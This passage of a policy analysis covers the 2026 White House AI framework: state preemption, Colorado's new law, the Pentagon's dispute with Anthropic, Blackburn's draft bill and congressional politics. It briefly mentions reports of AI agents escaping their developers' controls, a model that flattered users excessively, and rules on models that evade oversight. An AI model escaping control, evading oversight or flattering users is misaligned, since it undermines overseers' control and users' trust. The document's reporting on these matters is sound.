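Colorado's law changed after the White House published the framework. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the state's 2024 AI Act, which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had challenged (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

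The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. A business must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain what part the software played, and they can ask for corrections to their data and, where commercially reasonable, human review. The developer must give the business instructions and describe the software's known limitations and the categories of data used to train it.

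It is unclear whether this law would survive. A bank can lawfully refuse a loan without AI, and Colorado adds duties only when the bank uses software to help decide. The lawful-use clause could therefore apply, though Davis Wright Tremaine asked in March whether the White House was targeting laws on automated decisions. But the burden must also be undue. Federal law already makes lenders explain why they refuse credit, and Colorado accepts the federal notice if it covers the same points, so a judge could reasonably find that the extra burden on a bank is small. It might be larger for an employer that has never had to explain why it rejected an applicant.

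Colorado treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice under its general consumer protection act. The state could therefore argue that it is enforcing an ordinary consumer law, but the argument is not strong, because the duties apply only to automated decisions. The duty to describe training data might also count as regulating development, although a company could comply without changing how it trains its models.

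The part on liability is more secure. The Colorado General Assembly left existing product liability and discrimination law in place. If a business discriminates unlawfully with the help of the software, a court divides the blame between the business and the developer according to their fault. This section makes the developer liable only if the business used the product as the developer intended or advertised. Colorado therefore went some way toward the third-party clause on its own. A developer might still object to sharing the blame for a customer's unlawful decision, but it would be hard to call that misuse by a third party when the customer followed the developer's instructions.

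Chilson's description of state law as a growing threat to developers fitted Colorado better in April than by June. The state's old act required developers to prevent discrimination. Its replacement suggests that a state can loosen strict rules under pressure from industry and the courts, without a federal law forcing it to.

### How lawyers could call it both modest and assertive

Davis Wright Tremaine called the proposed preemption modest compared with the administration's earlier positions, which included support for the failed moratorium. The proposal does look restrained by that comparison, because it leaves states their general laws, zoning and control over government use of AI.

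ZwillGen called the same proposal "unusually assertive" compared with more ordinary federal preemption. In more ordinary cases, Congress might set minimum safety rules for one kind of product and let states add to them, or require a standard format for one kind of report. The White House wanted to remove the whole subject of AI development from the states' control, and to limit how they could regulate AI's use and hold its developers liable.

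The undefined terms also allow both descriptions. If courts read the three clauses narrowly, states would lose licensing rules for AI training, heavy restrictions on ordinary uses and automatic fines for users' crimes, though few such rules exist. Under a broad reading, they would also lose SB 53, notice requirements for chatbots and automated decisions, and lawsuits over foreseeable misuse. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the scope of the lawful-use and third-party clauses was "far from clear", so "modest" describes the administration's change of position better than the likely effect of a statute.

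### What state officials objected to

State attorneys general enforce most of the laws at issue, and many had opposed preemption before the White House published the framework. In November 2025, 36 of them wrote to Congress, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that they warned of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated. New York's Letitia James, who helped lead the effort, said every state should be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations".

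The opposition included Republicans, among them the attorneys general of Utah and New Hampshire, who helped James organize the letter. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* adds that some officials in states that did not sign, including Arkansas's attorney general and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had separately opposed federal preemption. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* described the March recommendations without taking a position on them.

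By September 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa had written to congressional leaders to ask for federal regulation, after reports of AI agents escaping their developers' controls. They said they were working to "hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws" but needed federal oversight to prevent disasters, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). Because they rely on those laws, the exception for general laws matters to them in practice, and so does any clause that might weaken it.

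They did not offer to give up their own powers in return. The coalition wanted Congress to preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) went further, stating that a federal law must not preempt state AI regulation and must let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. The White House had recommended preemption and had not mentioned states enforcing any new federal standard.

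At least one attorney general, Colorado's Phil Weiser, was open to preemption. He wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that it would be appropriate if the federal law was "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. His terms would give companies the consistency that Chilson wants, because every state would enforce the same rules. They would also address the objection that preemption gives companies immunity, because developers would still have duties and state attorneys general could sue them. To meet those terms, the White House would have to add the federal duties that it left out in March.

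## The free-market case that the framework restored a pro-AI policy

Free-market writers liked the framework largely because the White House had asked for so few of the strong federal duties that Weiser wanted for AI companies in return for preemption. On the day of the release, Reason reported that the administration was "returning to a pro-AI stance" only weeks after it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Chilson, whom the magazine quoted, however, called the framework "a clear continuation" of Trump's belief that removing barriers is the way to lead in AI. Whether the policy was a return or a continuation affects the term-sheet argument, because members of Congress who bargain over a president's terms need to know whether he will keep to them.

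### The dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company's terms barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

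On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or subvert a defense system. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

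Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March, 17 days before the White House published the framework.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results so far. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the designation violated the statute Hegseth had relied on. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the department was free to buy its AI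 elsewhere.

The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling stayed in effect. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings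 for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### What Reason welcomed and what it doubted

Reason thought preemption was perhaps the most important recommendation. It read the lawful-use clause as recognizing a "right to compute", meaning that people may use computers for any lawful purpose without the government's permission. A New Hampshire bill would write that right into state law. Reason contrasted the White House's refusal to create a federal AI regulator with New York's RAISE Act, which set up a state office to oversee large developers. It also approved of leaving copyright to the courts.

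The magazine was less sure about the electricity section. It called the section "a bit of a double-edged sword" because the White House combined faster permits for on-site power, which free-market writers favor, with a promise that data centers would not raise household bills.

Reason also thought the section on workers was partly unnecessary, since daily use of AI at work had already tripled since 2023. It worried that federal studies of how AI changes jobs could help officials penalize companies for adopting AI, as a New York bill sought to do. That danger seems remote because the White House asked only for research. The Foundation for American Innovation, another supporter, wanted better labor data to reduce uncertainty about AI's effects on employment.

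### The free-speech section

This group gave both its warmest praise and its sharpest criticism to the framework's fourth section. In that section, the White House asked Congress to stop the federal government from coercing AI providers "to ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons, and to give people redress when an agency tries to "dictate the information" an AI platform provides.

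Dean Ball, who had worked on the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, wrote on X that he was "especially heartened" by the section and agreed that Congress should protect the free speech rights of AI developers and users from government coercion. Reason, which included Ball's post in its article, found the section surprising from an administration it considered hostile to the First Amendment. It called the request "rather ironic" after the government had tried to compel certain outputs from Anthropic and punished the company for refusing.

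A law in the White House's words might not have protected Anthropic. The Department of War wanted a contract without two restrictions on use. It had not asked the company to make Claude express a political opinion, so government lawyers could argue that the dispute had nothing to do with "content". Anthropic would have a stronger case on motive, because Trump had called the company radical left and woke when he announced the ban. Ball's wording is broader than the White House's and would more clearly cover Lin's finding that Anthropic was punished for its public criticism.

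The First Amendment already prohibits that kind of retaliation, and Anthropic relied on it to win before Lin. But the appeals court in Washington rejected the company's free speech claim, so a clear statute could still help a company in the same position. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, a commentary for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, McGarry (2026) supported a right to redress, citing both the Biden administration's pressure on digital platforms and the Trump administration's attempts to change the editorial policies of media companies and platforms.

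Trump could restrain his own agencies without a new law. He could have withdrawn the order against Anthropic on the day he asked Congress to prohibit coercion, but the government continued to defend it in court. Members of Congress therefore had good reason to doubt that he would restrain the agencies if they left the free-speech section out of a bill.

### Thierer's "try-first" and "regulate-first"

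Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told Reason that the framework reflected Trump's "try-first" approach, while a rival Republican proposal, Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, reflected a "regulate-first" one. Blackburn had published a discussion draft of her bill two days before the framework was released. Thierer had used the same terms to contrast the United States with Europe in his September 2025 testimony to Congress at the hearing "AI at a Crossroads."

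A try-first policy lets a company release a product without asking permission, and the law deals with harm if it occurs. A regulate-first policy requires the company to satisfy detailed rules beforehand, even if nobody has shown that the product is dangerous. The R Street Institute called Blackburn's bill "completely at odds" with Trump's vision. It still had reservations about the framework, whose recommendations on online safety, copyright and speech would need careful work to satisfy the First Amendment.

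### Blackburn's draft

Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, presented her bill as a way to carry out Trump's wishes. Its full name begins "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance", whose initials spell TRUMP. The bill runs to 291 pages and 17 titles and includes KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. Reason (2025) had already criticized her December outline, noting that she once favored light regulation of the internet.

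The draft's liability rules are its largest departure from the framework. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), people could sue AI developers for negligence, breach of warranty, or under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. They could claim for physical injury, psychological anguish, financial loss, or damage to property or reputation. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they would not have to prove that a safer one existed. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue.

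A business that used someone else's model could also be liable. Suppose a tutoring company buys access to a model, substantially modifies it, and puts it in an app that injures a student. The draft would treat the tutoring company as a developer. If a court awarded $1 million and found both companies had contributed to the harm, the student could collect all of it from either one. That would protect the student if the tutoring company went bankrupt, but it could make the original developer pay for harm caused by another company's changes.

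Blackburn would also repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. McGarry thought this conflicted, at least in principle, with the framework's third-party clause. The repeal might affect chatbots less than social networks, since Section 230 may not cover generative AI.

The table shows the other main differences between the two documents.

| Subject | White House framework | Blackburn's draft |
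|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Leave fair use to the courts | Declare that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use |
| State laws | Preempt "undue burdens" and bar states from regulating AI development | Keep generally applicable state law and let states exceed some federal child safety rules |
| Frontier models | More expertise and planning in national security agencies | Mandatory federal evaluations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not take part |
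| Political bias | Stop federal officials from pressing companies to change content | Annual outside audits of high-risk AI systems for bias |
| Jobs | More federal research | Quarterly reports on AI-related layoffs from certain companies and federal agencies |

Blackburn promised "one federal rulebook", but Barnes & Thornburg warned clients not to assume they could stop complying with state AI laws, because her savings clause might preserve many of them. Companies could end up with new federal duties on top of existing state ones.

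"Regulate-first" describes only part of Blackburn's draft bill. Mandatory evaluations and annual audits fit Thierer's definition, but injury lawsuits come after the harm, as they do under a try-first policy. His best reply is that vague liability influences companies long before anyone sues. The Cato Institute made this argument about the draft's duty of care, which it thought would leave developers unsure whether their training methods satisfied the latest court rulings. It noted that OpenAI had once released a model that flattered users too much, then corrected it after they complained. Under Blackburn's bill, it argued, companies would keep postponing such releases while Chinese competitors went ahead.

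Blackburn's office answered the general objection in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues that makers of planes, coffee pots and medicines already owe their customers a duty of care. The comparison is fair for a duty to take reasonable care, since medicines can have unexpected effects too. It is less persuasive for strict liability, under which a developer might pay for a harm it had taken reasonable steps to prevent. Cato also objected to the audits because it thought, after Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon, that officials might use them to punish developers whose choices they disliked.

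The R Street Institute went further, writing that the bill "even flirts with the idea of nationalization of AI labs". This refers to a provision that would have the Department of Energy study nationalization, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). A study would not nationalize any company, but it would be odd to order one in a bill meant to encourage private innovation.

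Two law firms without a stake in the dispute saw more common ground. Alston & Bird thought the draft generally reflected the framework's priorities, with notable differences on copyright, developers' liability and Section 230. Steptoe called Blackburn's approach "distinctly different" but said it overlapped with the White House's in places. Blackburn and the White House both wanted parental controls, protection against digital replicas and limits on what households pay for data centers.

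Blackburn had worked with the White House on her draft and expected the negotiation to continue, a source told Axios for *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). In April her office announced that the bill "would address the six key objectives" of Trump's framework. By June the administration was offering KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, two large parts of her draft, in exchange for preemption. Thierer accurately described the difference between the two texts in March, but he overestimated how firmly the White House would hold to its position.

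### Pro-AI and pro-market

*A Foundation to Build Upon*, an assessment by the Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank in Louisiana, supports Chilson's reading. It called the framework "a natural progression" from Trump's earlier orders, beginning with the one he signed soon after his inauguration to remove barriers to AI. It compared the three pages of recommendations favorably with the many AI bills in state legislatures, although a list of requests will always be shorter than the laws needed to carry it out. It did not discuss Anthropic, and its evidence about the state bills came from a colleague of Chilson's at the Abundance Institute.

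Other free-market groups pointed out that a pro-AI policy is not necessarily a free-market one. The White House proposed grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI. McGarry objected that the technology would succeed without subsidies and that Congress should not interfere in the market to promote it. He also warned that letting parents vouch for a child's age would require intrusive checks to prove who the parents were. The Free State Foundation (2026) complained that the White House discussed competition with other countries but never made domestic competition an explicit goal.

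The same distinction helps explain the Anthropic dispute. The Department of War wanted to use AI with fewer restrictions, so in one sense its demand was pro-AI. But the department punished Anthropic for the terms on which the company was willing to sell, which is hard to reconcile with free markets. Reason and Chilson could therefore both be right, since Reason also considered how the government treated AI companies, while Chilson considered mainly the removal of regulatory barriers.

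### How far Congress could rely on the terms

If Chilson's reading is correct, members of Congress could expect that when a bill reached Trump's desk, he would still want roughly the same law he wanted in March. They could spend months negotiating over preemption without much fear that he would lose interest. On Reason's reading, he departed from his own policy in February and returned to it in March, so he might depart from it again. Members would then want to quickly pass a law that limits the executive branch as well as the states.

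Events in the next three months gave each reading some support. In May the White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on reviewing frontier models before their release. Lawfare reported that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it". His staff had evidently misjudged what he would sign, and any member of Congress drafting a bill for him should worry about making the same mistake.

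The order Trump did sign, on 2 June, asked companies to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called this a fundamental shift from the hands-off policy. The government's interest in the models was such a shift, but the reviews were voluntary. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Trump had rejected a stricter version because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness, as one would expect if Chilson's reading is right.

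His treatment of individual companies was much less steady. A memorandum of 6 June let the government end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly acted against administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed six days later, and Chilson himself described them as a change from the administration's earlier emphasis.

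Congress could therefore rely on Trump's wish to override state AI laws more safely than on his promise to stop coercing AI companies. Preemption would also be easier for companies to use in court. Once Congress preempted a state law, a company could cite the preemption as a defense whenever the state tried to enforce that law. A ban on federal coercion would restrain the administration itself, so companies would need a practical way to enforce it, and the White House left Congress to design one.

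## The endorsement by House Republican leaders and allied groups

Chilson thought Congress was nearly ready to act. In his April article, he wrote that members had done "an enormous amount of prep work on AI policy" and that the White House had now given them a plan for organizing it. House Republican leaders were the quickest to show support. Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026) appeared at 8:55 a.m. Washington time on 20 March. At 10:33 a.m., *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson and other senior Republicans had promised to work on the plan.

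### What the signers control

Five people signed the statement: Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and committee chairmen Brett Guthrie, Jim Jordan and Brian Babin. The Speaker sends each bill to one or more committees, the chairs decide whether their committees take it up, and the majority leader schedules votes of the full House. Most bills die because a committee never considers them, so any of the five could have seriously hurt an AI bill's chances by ignoring it.

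Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee matters most. It covers energy infrastructure, telecommunications and emerging technologies, according to *Fedorchak applauds White House AI framework* (Rep. Julie Fedorchak's office, 2026). The committee had also written the House's child safety bills, and Guthrie's spokesman called it "the tip of the spear when it comes to AI regulation in the House" in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Jordan's Judiciary Committee handles copyright, the courts and much of the law on liability. Babin's Science, Space and Technology Committee oversees federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would probably contribute to the industry-led standards the White House wanted.

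Preemption concerns at least two of these committees. The House referred the Democrats' GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's December 2025 executive order, to both Energy and Commerce and Judiciary, according to the text of the bill, *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards*. A preemption bill could stall in either committee, so it helped to have both chairmen's support. They could also decline to take up the Democrats' bill. But the chairman of the Education and Workforce Committee, which mainly handles job training, did not sign.

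In July 2024 the Senate passed a package that included KOSA, but it failed in the House because Republican leaders there opposed it, as Lennett (2026) recalled in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. The March statement made a similar failure less likely for a bill the White House supported.

### What they promised

The House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026) presented the House Republican leaders' statement as a commitment to act. The leaders said that "Congress must take action" and that House Republicans looked forward to "working across the aisle to enact a national framework". They named no bill and set no date. They mentioned certainty for innovators, protection for consumers and children's safety online, but did not endorse any specific recommendation.

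Their statement also avoids any mention of preemption or the states, although overriding state laws was the White House's main demand. The reference to "certainty" for innovators probably alludes to preemption. Republicans who wanted to override every state AI law could have signed this text alongside those who wanted only a child safety bill.

The leaders' quick endorsement is less impressive because the White House had worked with them on its plans beforehand, as Axios reported. Three days before the release, PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that House leaders and the administration hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. That plan was more specific than anything in the public statement and suggests that the leaders were serious about passing something, though they were endorsing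 a strategy they had helped prepare.

### The letter Chilson cites

Chilson's evidence of support is a letter to Congress from "more than thirty organizations", which he describes as consumer groups, small-business advocates, taxpayer organizations and technology policy centers. Independent Women (2026), a conservative group that signed the letter, published it with the date 24 March. The signers wrote that Trump had delivered the framework "today", so they probably prepared the text for the day of the release.

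The letter has 32 signature lines. They fall roughly into these types:

| Type of signer | Lines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National free-market and conservative groups | 14 | Americans for Prosperity, Abundance Institute, Cicero Institute |
| State think tanks | 6 | Pelican Institute, Bluegrass Institute, Rio Grande Foundation |
| Consumer and taxpayer groups | 4 | Consumer Choice Center, Americans for Tax Reform |
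| Technology trade associations and AI advocacy groups | 4 | Consumer Technology Association, NetChoice, Build American AI |
| Groups for older people, small businesses or children | 4 | 60 Plus Association, Stop Child Predators |

Chilson's description is accurate, but it makes the coalition sound more varied than it was. Nearly all of the signers favor light regulation. His "consumer groups" are free-market groups, and the Consumer Federation of America, a more traditional consumer group, condemned the framework the day it came out. Winters wrote in the federation's response that the framework's throughline was "protection of Big Tech bottom lines over everyday people". No labor union signed, and Advancing American Freedom, a conservative advocacy group, accounts for two of the 32 signature lines.

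The letter is not independent of Chilson either. He signed it, and his article follows its wording closely, with the same account of Trump rejecting Biden's "fear-driven approach" and the same figure of nearly $3 trillion in investment.

The signers urged Congress to "adopt the President's national AI framework" and warned that the United States might otherwise lose its lead to China. Like the House leaders, they did not name a bill or use the word "preemption", though they asked for "a consistent national standard for AI development". Some of the same people had been more direct in January, when a coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked Congress for "a limited period of federal preemption" while it worked out a lasting national law. The White House then proposed preemption with no end date, and Americans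 for Prosperity was the first signatory of the March letter.

Public records show industry money behind a few of the signers. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the super PAC $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The news site NOTUS reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave the same amount. It also reported that Leading the Future passed some of its money to Build American AI. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, notes that Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. NOTUS also listed the investor Joe Lonsdale, who founded the Cicero Institute, among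 the super PAC's main donors.

Google named Americans for Tax Reform in its 2025 list of the groups that receive its most substantial policy contributions. NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association openly represent technology companies. These ties don't prove that any group signed for money, and Americans for Tax Reform opposed regulation long before AI became a political issue. But a member of Congress would learn little about public opinion from the letter, because most of its signers could be expected to like the framework.

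Conservative groups concerned with child safety were harder to satisfy. Janet Vestal Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future, which was spending at least $10 million on the issue, called the framework "an excellent start" in Mitchell's (2026) *'The Framework Is Everything'*, but wanted a final law to include KOSA and Hawley's GUARD Act. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project wanted age checks for app stores and pornography sites. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, said the White House had deliberately left its text open-ended to accommodate such requests. Chilson told Mitchell that the "art of the deal" would be letting everybody claim a win. These interviews support Chilson's term-sheet reading better than the letter does, because they show groups saying what they want in exchange for their support.

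### Republicans with other priorities

Five days after the release, the White House described the trade more openly than it had in the framework. Michael Kratsios told an Axios conference that "we can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it", according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take'* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, who had voted against the 2025 moratorium, welcomed the change. He thought a federal standard was "a very different thing" from merely canceling state laws, and said the framework could work if it protected children, kept data centers from raising electricity rates and let states keep their zoning laws.

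Hawley also insisted that state child safety laws remain in place "no matter what", and was encouraged that the framework exempted them. But Kraus thought the exemption might not cover state laws written specifically for AI. If the House wrote the exemption narrowly, Hawley could withdraw his support.

At the same conference, Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, put innovation first and said that startups could not survive fifty sets of rules. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* compared how she and Hawley reacted to a Los Angeles verdict that week, in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, while Cammack called it "more of a level-setter". Axios found Republicans divided on three of the framework's main subjects: whether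 platforms should be liable for harm to children, how to protect creators whose work trains AI, and what to do about local opposition to data centers.

Senators also had their own bills to promote. Marsha Blackburn called the framework a roadmap, but by mid-April she was presenting her draft as "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee", according to *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026). Ted Cruz, whose Senate Commerce Committee would consider most AI legislation, supported the White House, though his committee's spokesperson directed Axios to the AI framework Cruz had already written.

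Many Republicans in state government objected to preemption itself. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March that they were "deeply concerned" about federal officials pressing states to drop AI bills. The immediate cause was a Utah bill that would have required AI developers to publish safety and child protection plans. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the White House had killed it with a one-line memo calling it "unfixable". A White House official replied that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children.

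These lawmakers remained unconvinced by the framework. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who had sponsored a chatbot safety bill, told NPR she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing, because it took too long. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, liked the idea of a strong federal law but wanted states to keep their powers until one existed. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, was more positive and saw the framework as an improvement on the ten-year moratorium, which he had found "genuinely scary," but he still worried about Trump's closeness to the AI industry.

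### How far apart the parties were

The GUARDRAILS Act drew 35 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics' summary of the bill (2026). A week later, Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy introduced it in the Senate. Democratic Senator Edward Markey called the framework an "offensive proposal" in *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order* (2026) and accused Trump of repaying technology companies for campaign donations.

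Other Democrats were willing to negotiate. Representative Josh Gottheimer called the framework a "half-measure" in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026), but he approved of its steps on child safety and energy costs. He would accept preemption if a comprehensive federal standard "effectively replaces what states have built", and said voluntary standards would not be enough. Colorado's attorney general set similar terms.

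The most important opening came from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who had led her party's negotiations over both failed attempts at preemption in 2025. On 27 March the *AI & Tech Brief* (2026), a Washington Post newsletter that Representative Ted Lieu's office republished, quoted her as "committed to developing a federal standard that works". She said the White House had identified "key areas to address" but endorsed none of its recommendations. The newsletter described House Democratic leaders as highly skeptical.

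Reason, which liked much of the framework, had judged on the first day that Johnson's hope of working with Democrats "may be more aspirational than realistic", because House Democrats had denounced Trump's AI Action Plan and Senate Democrats had opposed the 2025 moratorium. The opposition to the moratorium is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost every Republican senator also voted to remove it, and a bill that added federal protections would be a different offer. Cantwell's response suggests that some Democrats saw it that way. Still, Gottheimer's terms were far from the White House's, and Reason's cautious wording was about right.

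### The sixty-vote hurdle

Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats in March 2026, so they needed at least seven Democrats. Each Republican who opposed a bill would add one to that number, so if Hawley, Blackburn and one colleague rejected it as too weak on child safety, its sponsors would need ten Democrats.

The 2025 moratorium avoided this hurdle because it was part of a budget bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority. But Senate rules largely restrict such bills to provisions that change federal spending or revenue, so the Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal funds. A national law with rules for chatbots, copyright and age checks would not qualify for this process.

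House leaders cannot supply Senate votes, and concessions that attract senators may lose support in the House. The clearest example is KOSA's duty of care, which Blackburn and many Senate Democrats wanted but Guthrie's committee had removed from its own version. Republicans also had only a narrow majority in the House, and according to the Post newsletter, a bill would probably need Democratic votes there too.

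The endorsement was good evidence that House leaders would give an AI bill committee time and a vote, but poor evidence that the bill would pass, because party leaders endorse most of what their president asks for. If they endorsed 95% of the requests that eventually become law and 90% of those that fail, their endorsement would raise a request's chance of becoming law from 10% to only about 10.5%. A favorable comment from a Democrat such as Cantwell, who had no duty to support Trump, should have changed a forecast more.

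Bloomberg Government noted on the day of the release that Democrats might be reluctant to make a deal before November because they were optimistic about winning control of Congress. The following week, Gottheimer said he hoped his party would "be governing next year" and that it was preparing its own AI agenda. By 13 April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described a federal standard as unlikely that year, since Congress also had to deal with a war in Iran and fund the government before members left to campaign.

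## What Congress did with the framework by December 2026

Chilson predicted that the framework's four pages could set national AI policy "for a generation" if members of Congress followed the President. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the chance of Congress adopting it soon was remote. The firm was right as of early December 2026, when no part of the framework had become law and Congress had not preempted any state AI law.

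The firm deserves only modest credit, because Congress fails to act on most requests within nine months. Chilson's forecast covers a much longer period and depends on a condition that Congress has not met, so it is too early to call it wrong. A better test of the framework's influence is how many of its terms lawmakers used in their own bills.

### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed House response was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. According to Roll Call, the draft dealt mainly with AI model safety and AI's effects on workers.

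Its main duties would apply to large developers of frontier models, with almost the same thresholds for revenue and catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. Each developer would have to publish a plan explaining how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The plan would also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy), responds to serious safety incidents, and deals with models that might evade oversight inside the company.

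The maximum penalty is $1 million per day, much heavier than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A company that broke the rules for 30 days could owe $30 million. That is 6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but only 0.06% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, so Colorado's new law on automated decisions would mostly survive. The draft settles in the states' favor a question the White House had left open with its phrase "unduly burden".

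Trahan's office listed some of the laws that would no longer apply, including California's AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks for AI-generated content. Without AB 2013, authors who suspect a company copied their work would lose a source of information, and the White House had proposed nothing to replace it. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", because their rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers belonged at the federal level. State attorneys general would still enforce those rules.

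Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. The difference mainly affects what states could do next. Suppose the federal rule gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and California later decided that 3 days was safer. If the federal rule were a floor, California could impose the shorter deadline. Under the draft, it would have to wait until the three years ended. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and objected that the draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling".

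Carson's group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify preemption.

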